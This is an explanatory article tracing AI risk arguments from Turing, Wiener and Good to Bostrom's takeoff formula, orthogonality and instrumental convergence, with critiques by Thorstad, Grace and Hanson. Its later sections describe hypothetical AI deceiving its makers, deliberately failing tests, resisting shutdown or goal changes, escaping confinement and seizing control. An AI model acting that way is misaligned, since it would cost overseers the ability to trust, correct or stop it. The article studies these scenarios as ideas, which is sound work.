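# How concern about advanced AI moved from a single great transformation to generative models

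## What did early writers fear, and what is a generative model?

Since the first digital computers of the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, computer scientists and later philosophers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) able to match human thinking could escape human control, which might lead to human extinction. For most of this time no such AI existed, so writers reasoned about an imagined one, usually a single machine that would improve itself, overtake humanity and remake the world in a short time. From about 2016 many researchers stopped relying on such a sudden change in their arguments. From 2019 their attention moved to generative models, the large neural networks behind chatbots and image generators, which already exist and which developers improve version by version.

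Two terms recur throughout the debate. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) credits this definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who deliberately left open how anyone would build such a system. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Burden and colleagues define it relative to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a system could be well aligned with one company and still harm everyone else.

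### Size, speed, jumps and control

Early writers often treated four separate questions as one: how large the change would be, how fast it would come, whether capability would depart abruptly from its earlier trend, and whether one system or project would hold the new power.

The usual term for AI defined by the size of its effects is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition doesn't specify how the machine works or whether it thinks as a human does. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found that other people used the term for much smaller changes, on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine, and proposed "radically transformative AI"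 for Karnofsky's sense. They also divided transformation into generality (how many areas of life change), fundamentality (how basic the change is to the way people live) and extremity (a large change within a short time). Extremity combines size and speed, but their own example shows why it helps to keep the two separate. Nuclear weapons suddenly and permanently changed conflicts between great powers, but they affected far fewer parts of life than electricity, which spread over decades.

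Fast progress is easy to mistake for a discontinuity, which is a jump in capability far above what the previous trend predicted. If a measurable ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. This growth has no discontinuity, because it follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a forecaster who fitted that line in the first year could have predicted the value in the third. If another ability doubles every ten years and then quadruples in a single month, it makes twenty years of ordinary progress in that month. This is a large discontinuity, even though the fourfold gain is smaller than the eightfold gain the first ability makes every year.

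A discrete transformation, meaning a very large change that happens quickly and separates a clear before from a clear after, can therefore occur even when every underlying trend is smooth. Smooth growth lets people see the change coming, but with eightfold growth a year they would have little time to act.

Who holds the power depends on the gap between the leader and the rest. If ability doubles every four months, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 2.8 times as capable. If ability doubles every two years, the same project is less than 20 percent more capable. Faster progress therefore turns the same lead in time into a larger advantage in ability. But we can't infer from fast progress whether the lead will be six months or six days, or whether being 2.8 times as capable is close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control of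 the world against all opposition.

### The purpose put into the machine

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had set out the theory of the digital computer in the 1930s, gave two talks on machine intelligence in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he said that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such ideas up to 1993, lists this as the earliest description of a quick move from machine intelligence to machine rule. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even so, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in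 *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks, 2019). Turing expected machines to overtake people quickly, but he did not claim a break in any trend, and he wrote of machines in the plural.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made a more exact argument based on an existing program. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described how computers at IBM played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, each with a fixed numerical weight, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine periodically reviews the record of past games and switches to the weights that fit best with winning. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, the checkers machine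 could clearly beat its programmer.

Wiener thought people could lose control of a machine that was no cleverer than they were. Within a limited range, a machine acts much faster than a human being, and its makers may not understand what it did until long after it has finished. Human control depends on feedback, in which a person acts, sees the result and corrects. Wiener compared an operator who has lost track of the machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no report of where his limbs are. The operator has a working off switch but does not learn in time that he should use it.

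Wiener's examples are quite mundane. The owner of a bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A military planner trains a machine on war games because nobody can practice real nuclear war. The rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, so the machine may find a policy that wins on points but leads to the nation's destruction. Wiener wrote that if people cannot intervene once the machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also thought it was difficult to have a servant that is both intelligent and obedient, since complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

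This is an early form of the alignment problem, and it does not depend on a sudden jump in machines' abilities. The only speed that matters in Wiener's argument is how fast a machine works, not how fast machines improve from year to year. The argument also does not require a single supreme machine, since the same problem could arise in a thousand separate bottle factories.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that, unless it malfunctions, it produces only what people have put into it. Wiener had already rejected the second claim, arguing that the learning program came up with tactics nobody had foreseen. Even if Samuel was right, the bottle factory would still ruin its owner, because the owner gave it the wrong instruction.

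### The intelligence explosion

Later writers expected a sudden change because of a mechanism described by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, people can set it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

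The argument took its lasting form in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

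These premises show that a machine above a certain level could help make better machines. They do not show how fast the improvement would go, because that depends on how much harder each step is than the one before, and Good gave no estimate of it. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most people who have tried to model an intelligence explosion have therefore assumed faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Thorstad thinks they need much stronger evidence for that assumption than they have offered.

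The expectation that progress would jump off the trend comes from a different idea, that of a threshold. In 1949 lectures quoted by Muehlhauser, the mathematician John von Neumann said that machines below a critical size will only build machines simpler than themselves, while above that size the process "can become explosive". Good's argument has the same form. Progress follows the pace of human research as long as people do the designing, but past progress is no longer a guide once machines do it. How sharp the break would be depends on whether machines take over the design work all at once or piece by piece, and Good wrote as though a first machine would take it over at a definite moment.

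Good was no pessimist. He opened the 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His more worried remarks came later. In 1970 he considered the proposal that people should stand ready to switch the machine off, and described how it might get around them. It could recommend whom to appoint as its operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who did not fear losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. He concluded that safety would have to depend on the machine's motives, and called for an association to study the question, with the safeguards thoroughly discussed by 1980.

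In a 1966 passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, a writer named Cade considered who would hold power if a government built a machine of superhuman ability at great national cost. The government could limit the data the machine receives and get worse advice, or leave the data unrestricted and hand over control of the country. Any nation that gave up control for better advice would soon dominate the others, so the others would have to follow or submit, and the process would end in "a single supreme central authority". Cade's scenario depends only on rivalry between nations and doesn't require machines that improve themselves.

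Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared what people would believe about machines, a fear that could come true without any improvement in the machines. He was alarmed by his own program, ELIZA, which he published in 1966 and which had almost no ability. It looked for keywords in what a user typed and fitted parts of the sentence into stock replies. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, which was easy because a therapist can turn most statements back into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs for treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to hand certain tasks to computers, including those that call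 for compassion or judgement, even if computers turn out to be able to do them.

### The singularity and its critics

The word "singularity" came into this debate through von Neumann, who spoke of technical progress so rapid that human affairs as we know them could not continue. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the word in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and changed its meaning. Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress that kept getting faster. For Vinge, the essential part was the creation of an intellect greater than the human one, without which people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He expected such an intellect within thirty years and thought it might come through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology.

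Vinge also argued that nobody could lock such a mind up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A year for the prisoner would be like half a minute for the jailers. Over some years, Vinge reasoned, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to escape. The scenario assumes an enormous difference in speed from the start, and Vinge's conclusion holds only if a machine reaches that point before anyone has learned to deal with its weaker predecessors.

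Others used "singularity" to describe a smoother and more cheerful change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended exponential curves of technical progress and put the singularity in 2045. He expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years' worth of progress without departing from the curve. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it, as Burden and colleagues recount, and compared belief in the singularity to the Christian expectation of the Rapture.

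The economist Robin Hanson reasoned from the record of economic growth rather than from a theory of machine intelligence. In work from 1998 onwards, he described human history as a series of growth modes, each roughly exponential and far faster than the last. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the age of hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years after the invention of farming. Since the industrial revolution, it has doubled about every fifteen years. The first change sped growth up more than 250 times and the second about sixty times. Another change of that size would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause would be machine intelligence, perhaps in the form of human brains copied into computers.

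In this picture, the shift between modes is a real break in the trend of world output, but the new mode belongs to a whole economy with many firms and owners, and no single machine need be in charge. The evidence is weak because two transitions are very few to generalise from, and figures for prehistoric output are guesses from population. As a warning, Thorstad describes a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the acceleration of world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Demographers now project that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, also objects that friendly machines and enormous growth might still leave most people worse off, if firms compete for growth above all and food and other essentials become unaffordable.

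Some people wanted to bring this prospect about. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty years old and without a university degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build advanced AI as soon as possible, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky recognized the dangers and wanted the machine to be "Friendly", meaning benevolent and on the whole good for humanity. But he seems to have thought at this time that a superintelligence would be controllable if its makers got that right. His default scenario combined all four of the matters set out above. The first machine able to rewrite itself would rapidly become superintelligent, and because it improved so fast it would have, at least in potential, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The outcome would then depend on what that one machine chose to do with its power.

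Yudkowsky came to think that haste was a mistake, and the institute stopped trying to bring about advanced AI and turned to its risks. Burden and colleagues find no clear date for the change. By 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, it worked mainly on the risks, and it later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Pueyo, the habit of sorting the first superintelligences into hostile and friendly ones, with little expected in between, goes back to Yudkowsky's writing of 2001. Pueyo objects that this turned a political question into a technical one. His objection is largely to the assumption of one dominant machine, because if a single machine is going to decide everything, its programming looks like the only question that matters.

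Most scientists working on AI took no part in any of this. In 2008 and 2009 the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on AI's long-term future, led by its president, Eric Horvitz, and Bart Selman. The members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. In a later account quoted by Thorstad, Horvitz and Selman regretted a tendency to dwell on radical outcomes "while overlooking the broad spectrum of opportunities and challenges" that AI presented. The panel did favour more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems to avoid surprises, a request in line with Wiener's concerns. Its public summary reported the members' judgement without identifying a flaw in Good's argument.

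### How developers make a language model

Present concern centres on generative models, which do not much resemble the machine in these stories. A generative model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of data to produce text, images or other output; a language model is one that produces text. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetical operations. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what it computes, and large models have many billions of them.

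The network is trained to predict the next word, or strictly the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. The mathematician Claude Shannon described something like a language model in the 1940s. Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word that could follow. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that did follow. The penalty is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The program changes all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. To write, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

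This first stage is pre-training. Predicting the text well draws on many skills, because it contains sums, translations, legal arguments and computer programs. A network that can do some arithmetic, for example, predicts the next figure in a sum better than one that cannot. Earlier language models were trained for one job each, such as translation, and did badly at others. Burden and colleagues describe two ways developers overcame this limitation. In fine-tuning, they take a copy of the pre-trained model and train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use, which is much quicker than pre-training. In prompting, they leave the weights unchanged and put the task into the input, as an instruction or a few worked examples. With suitable prompts, GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, could add numbers, summarise, answer questions and write poems without separate training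 for each.

The chatbots that most people know have gone through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind that people rate highly. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Before most of this work was done, Burden and colleagues judged that these models were of little help with practical tasks, a view that now looks outdated.

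Policymakers have several names for such systems. The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI" for models that can do many different tasks, while the British government focused its 2023 AI safety summit on "frontier AI". The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

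Generative models differ most from the machine Yudkowsky had in mind around 2000, a program that its designers would write deliberately, give a goal and allow to rewrite its own code. Good's earlier ideas were closer to generative models. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he doubted that programming alone would be enough, and in 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His 1965 paper has about four pages on ultraintelligent machines and their value, and about twenty on cell assemblies, a theory of how groups of neurons in the brain might work together.

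Developers write a language model's training program and choose its data, but they do not write the rules by which it answers. Training produces weights, a large set of numbers that even the developers can only partly interpret. Developers also do not write a goal into the model the way Wiener's factory owner sets a target for bottles. Pre-training penalizes poor predictions, and later training rewards outputs that people or automatic checks prefer. Any aims the model shows in use result from both kinds of training and the prompt.

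Self-improvement also works differently. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it answers. The model can write code for training its successor, but a developer still has to gather data, find many specialised chips and run the training, which takes weeks or months for the largest models.

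## How was a sudden transformation supposed to happen?

Good never estimated how fast self-improving machines would improve, and Vinge assumed a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it. Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made the fullest attempt to fill these gaps. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) built a single argument from ideas that he, Yudkowsky, Hanson and others had developed over the previous decade or so. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and Burden and colleagues recount that it brought the subject to a much wider audience.

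Bostrom spread the argument over several chapters. As a list of premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. People will at some point build a machine about as capable as a human being across the whole range of intellectual work.
2. Its intelligence will then rise far above the human level within minutes to a few years, because the machine will do more and more of the work of improving itself.
3. The first project to get there will finish before its rivals catch up, and its machine will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
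4. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so without special care the machine may well want something that leaves no room for human welfare (the orthogonality thesis).
5. Almost any final goal gives a powerful agent reasons to gather resources, protect itself and remove threats (instrumental convergence).
6. The makers will not find out in time, because a machine with such a goal has reason to behave well for as long as they could stop it (the treacherous turn).
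7. So a plausible default outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

"Default" here means what happens unless someone deliberately prevents it. Bostrom did not claim that human-level AI was near, and he warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

### A formula for self-improvement

For the speed of the takeoff, Bostrom proposed a simple formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making the system smarter, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. With I for intelligence, O for optimisation power and R for recalcitrance:

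dI/dt = O/R

At first, the project's own staff and researchers elsewhere do nearly all the work of improving the machine. As the machine gets better, it contributes more, until it does more of the work than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom called the crossover. From then on, any gain in intelligence also adds to the effort that produces the next gain.

Suppose the machine already does all the work of improving itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. Let I start at 1, with a constant of proportionality of 0.5 per year. If each unit of improvement stays equally hard, dI/dt = 0.5·I. Intelligence then grows exponentially, as I = e^(0.5t). It doubles about every 1.4 years and reaches ten after 4.6 years.

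If improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter, so that R falls in inverse proportion to I, then dI/dt = 0.5·I² and I = 1/(1 − 0.5t). The first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. Intelligence reaches ten times its starting level after 1.8 years and becomes infinite at year 2. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the formula must fail before then, but by that point the machine could already be far more intelligent than any human.

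If R instead rises with the square of I, then dI/dt = 0.5/I and I = √(1 + t). The first three doublings then take 3, 12 and 48 years, and intelligence takes 99 years to grow tenfold.

| As intelligence rises, each further unit is ... | dI/dt | Time to tenfold | Time to a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| easier, in proportion to I | 0.5·I² | 1.8 years | just under 2 years |
| equally hard | 0.5·I | 4.6 years | 13.8 years |
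| harder, in proportion to I | 0.5 | 18 years | 1,998 years |
| harder, in proportion to I² | 0.5/I | 99 years | about a million years |

All four machines put all their resources into improving themselves and start at the same speed, so someone who measured only the first few weeks could hardly tell them apart. Self-improvement alone is therefore not enough to produce an explosion. The outcome depends on how the returns to research change as intelligence grows.

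Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, made this point with a version of the third row, in which effort and recalcitrance both rise in step with intelligence, so intelligence grows linearly. He also complained that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities. Benthall was wrong to say that Bostrom never considered rising recalcitrance. Bostrom allowed for a moderate rise, but expected effort to grow enough to outweigh it.

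### Would improvement get easier or harder?

Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might drop sharply around the human level. The owners of a program that worked could buy or rent far more computers to run many more copies, or faster ones. He called this available computing power a hardware overhang. There might also be a content overhang, a store of existing material the program could quickly learn from. A program that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks and know more than any person. Finding the last missing insight might also turn a mediocre system into a very good one almost at once.

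Bostrom's best-known numerical example starts from a system that has been doubling in ability every eighteen months while people put a constant amount of effort into it. Under the formula, each unit of improvement has therefore been getting easier in proportion to the ability already reached. Bostrom let this trend continue and added the machine's own effort. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and ability becomes infinite at 18 months. He offered the example only as an illustration. He concluded that a takeoff lasting minutes to years looked more likely than one lasting decades, though he did not rule out a slower one.

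Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, thought this part of the argument failed. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014) she broke it into ten steps and found the approach to the crossover the most doubtful. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This is recursive self-improvement, but nobody would notice it. The feedback is strong only if a project produces most of what it uses, and hardly any organisation does.

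Grace also looked at whether a sudden increase in funding speeds up progress. Spending on renewable energy research in rich countries rose sharply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little effect on several measures of how the technologies improved. This was a quick look at one field, but it is evidence against the assumption that a surge of interest in a promising AI project would speed it up proportionally.

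Participants in the reading group also objected that if reading the internet or adding computers makes a system much better, its developers will surely do both on the way to human level, so no overhang will be left when the takeoff starts. Developers do train language models on enormous amounts of text from the beginning. Someone replied that a system might be unable to use these resources until it crosses some threshold of understanding, but then the threshold needs to be explained.

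A year before Bostrom's book appeared, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the question more rigorous in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identified the central unknown as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking someone gets back from investing thinking in better algorithms or faster computers, and how much of that they can invest again. He wanted people on each side to write down the return curves they believed in, so that others could check which ones were already inconsistent with history.

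Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Over several million years, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Natural selection did not have to work vastly harder for each later step, and those later steps led to language, science and cities. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that returns to intelligence do not fall off steeply at around this level. But people also began to accumulate knowledge over generations, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better individual brains. Selection also favours brains that help with survival and reproduction, and these need not be proportionally better at designing brains.

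Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from the history of research. He argues that in most fields, people find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry kept increasing its research effort. By 2014, each doubling took about eighteen times as much effort as in 1971, which contradicts the assumption of constant effort in Bostrom's example. Increases in computing power also seem to help less and less. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

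The eighteenfold rise in effort per doubling is less damaging to Bostrom than it looks, because his recalcitrance measures effort per unit gained. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those years, so the last doubling added over a million times as many transistors as the first. Even with eighteen times the effort, the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 50,000. If we measure intelligence in transistors, recalcitrance fell steeply, much as Bostrom assumed. If we measure it in chess rating points, and each doubling adds the same number of points, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold. Thorstad's objection therefore rests mainly on his claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. He has a good case, since few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as their transistor counts grew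 by that factor. But no one has yet found a unit of intelligence that would settle the question.

Defenders of the intelligence explosion can also accept that ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad acknowledges that several of them build this into their models. If every doubling of ability needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but a machine with twice the ability does twice as much research in a year, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings take only four years in total. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the one before, it takes one and a half times as long, and growth slows. The dividing line is a factor of two, so diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion only if they are steep enough.

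Bottlenecks are a separate obstacle, because a single process that is hard to speed up can delay the rest. If a machine speeds up nine tenths of a calculation without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole calculation runs only ten times faster. Thorstad expects something similar in AI development, which depends on mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. Bostrom agreed that growth through physical construction would be slower than growth through software, but his argument relied on software and existing computers for most of the machine's improvement. This requires software that can improve enormously before it needs new hardware. Thorstad doubts that it can, because computer scientists have been refining search methods and neural networks for decades.

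Benthall reached a similar conclusion by looking at prediction, an ability that an intelligent agent needs for nearly everything else. A predictor can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better prior beliefs or collecting better data. Accuracy can't improve once the calculation is perfect, and the hardware limits speed. Prior beliefs are by definition what the machine has before it sees any evidence, so it has no intelligent way to improve them by thought alone. After that, it can improve only by getting better data from the world. His analysis shows why a machine that only studies its own code would run out of improvements, but not whether this would happen just above the human level or far above it.

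### One project or a whole economy?

Very fast growth would not necessarily put one machine in charge. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a heated debate about this in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Both thought that machines with human abilities would make growth far faster than ever before, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen.

Yudkowsky expected the transformation to happen inside a single project. An AI that finds a better way to think can apply it to its own thinking at once, without asking anyone or selling anything, and the improved AI then looks for another. He doubted that rival projects could copy many of these improvements, because a piece of one mind would not simply fit into a mind with a different design. A small team might therefore go from having an unremarkable program to controlling the world while the rest of the economy carried on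 as usual.

Hanson argued that this would make AI unlike nearly every other technology. New tools have always helped people to make better tools, but the gains spread, because firms buy most of what they need from others, hire one another's staff and copy what works. He thought no sensible investor would back a company that promised to build tools for making better tools and keep them to itself until it outgrew the world. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, pursued a similar plan in the 1960s. He hoped that a team which used its own computer tools to build better ones would improve faster and faster. The team produced remarkable inventions but never came close to pulling far ahead of everyone else. Hanson also thought that intelligence consists of a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which a single project could not quickly produce on its own.

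Yudkowsky answered that earlier tools left the human brain unchanged. A better mouse speeds up one part of an engineer's day, while a better AI speeds up all of the AI's work. This difference is real but only applies once the AI does most of the work, so it leads back to Grace's question about when a project reaches the crossover. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* extends Bostrom's formula to an AI that can divide its effort between improving itself and trading with others. Events come to resemble Yudkowsky's scenario if the AI would grow fastest through improvements that nobody else can use, but they resemble Hanson's more closely the more the AI gains from trade.

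Bostrom took a position close to Yudkowsky's but thought the outcome depended on the speed of the takeoff. If a takeoff lasts a few days and the nearest rival is some months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will be partway through at once and none is likely to get far enough ahead. He recognised that followers can imitate a leader, but thought this might fail once the gap grew too wide, as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front.

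The equations show why a project can gain a decisive strategic advantage without a discontinuity. If two projects follow the same exponential curve six months apart, the leader is always 1.28 times as intelligent as the follower. On the curve that becomes infinite at year 2, the leader is 3.5 times as intelligent at 1.8 years and 26 times at 1.98 years. The lead remains six months throughout, and both projects follow a smooth curve. A sudden jump by one project would have the same effect, but accelerating growth is enough if rivals cannot copy the leader.

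The leader would not necessarily use its advantage. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both favoured threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought that what holds people back might not restrain a machine. A single machine would not have to worry, as human conspirators do, that its allies would turn on it next. Most people would not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine's goal might make such a bet attractive. With a large enough technological lead, a takeover might also require little sacrifice.

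Much of the argument depends on there being one winner. In a simple model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, if one AI will control everything, people survive only if that AI happens to be aligned. If many AIs bargain, the same probability of alignment becomes the share of the world's resources that goes to AIs on humanity's side, and most people would prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything. But Cappelen and his coauthors add that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, or that the aligned ones might be weaker, and they do not conclude which world is safer.

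### What would the machine want?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A superintelligence could in principle care only about calculating the digits of pi. Because people associate great intelligence with wisdom or kindness, they may expect a superintelligence to have these too, and the thesis is meant to counter that inference.

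The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it cannot show that bad goals are likely. Bostrom therefore also argued that a goal such as counting digits is much easier to specify than human welfare, so developers who take no special trouble may end up giving a machine a simple goal instead. This is plausible if developers write the machine's goal down as a formula, and less obvious if they don't.

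Instrumental convergence explains why a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with quite different goals would develop the same "drives", because certain things are useful for nearly any purpose. A system has a reason to preserve itself, because it cannot reach its goal if it no longer exists. It has similar reasons to improve its abilities, acquire resources and prevent anyone from changing its goal. Bostrom's well-known example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It does not hate people, but it turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to interfere.

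A more modest target doesn't obviously help. Burden and colleagues describe a version in which the AI has to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It makes them, but it can never be certain that it has counted correctly. Another count always raises the probability of success a little, so it has a reason to turn the planet into machinery for counting paperclips.

The example assumes an agent that maximizes one quantity and ignores everything else. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures that we know of, don't behave this way. General intelligence therefore doesn't require such behavior. Philosophers also still dispute how much follows from the mathematics. Cappelen and colleagues report a result by J. Dmitri Gallow that some traditional arguments for convergence may fail in standard decision theory if we know nothing about the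 AI's goals. They reply that the case for convergence is stronger if the AI operates among people who keep replacing it and frustrating its goals.

An agent can also seek power without destroying its rivals, as most states do. But states deter one another, and deterrence requires roughly comparable strength. Bostrom similarly thought that a machine without serious rivals would probably expand without limit, but that the reasons for doing so might not hold for an agent surrounded by others of similar power. Neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence depends on how quickly the AI arrived, but a weak agent with the same goals and reasons can do little harm.

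### The treacherous turn and the single chance

Bostrom argues that keeping a machine in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well would not show whether it is friendly. An unfriendly machine that understood its position would also behave well so that it would be released. It might deliberately fail some tests of ability to avoid alarming anyone, and if it suspected that its makers could read its thoughts, it might adjust those too.

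He described how a sensible society could let this happen. Over several decades, AI systems come to drive cars and trucks and steer military drones. There are some fatal accidents, and each time the remedy is a smarter system, which has fewer accidents. People conclude from a lot of good data that smarter AI is safer AI. When a project nears superintelligence, its system behaves better with every improvement until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. By then, the people who had warned of disaster have a long record of false alarms.

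An AI could behave well and later turn harmful without having planned to. Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. While it has few options, it delights the sponsor by giving useful answers, earning money and being pleasant company. Once it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, it finds that doing so serves the goal better. Its goal has not changed, and the sponsor could learn nothing from its past good behaviour about what it would do with the new option.

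Bostrom concluded from these premises that people would probably get only one chance to make superintelligence safe. Engineers normally make a technology safe by trial and error, correcting the design of a bridge or an aircraft after some have failed. A project to build superintelligence can also fail many times in harmless ways, such as by running out of money or producing a machine that never becomes very intelligent. But a machine with a decisive strategic advantage would prevent its makers from switching it off, replacing it or changing its goal, so Bostrom wrote that the number of failures of this kind is "either zero or one". Experience with weaker machines would be a poor guide, because they would have had strong reasons to behave differently. The method of control would have to work the first time a machine was strong enough to gain such an advantage, and its makers would have to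 develop the method before they could try it on such a machine.

The treacherous turn is an abrupt change in behaviour, but it can happen while ability rises smoothly. In Bostrom's story of the cars and drones, AI improves gradually for decades. Tom Adamczewski, who studied these arguments at the Future of Humanity Institute, nevertheless held that the treacherous turn depends on a discontinuity, as do the decisive strategic advantage and the impossibility of trial and error. One argument for his view is that machines too simple to deceive anyone should be followed by machines that try and get caught, and only later by one that deceives everyone. If progress is gradual, people will meet the clumsy deceivers first and can learn from them, but a jump in ability could skip that stage.

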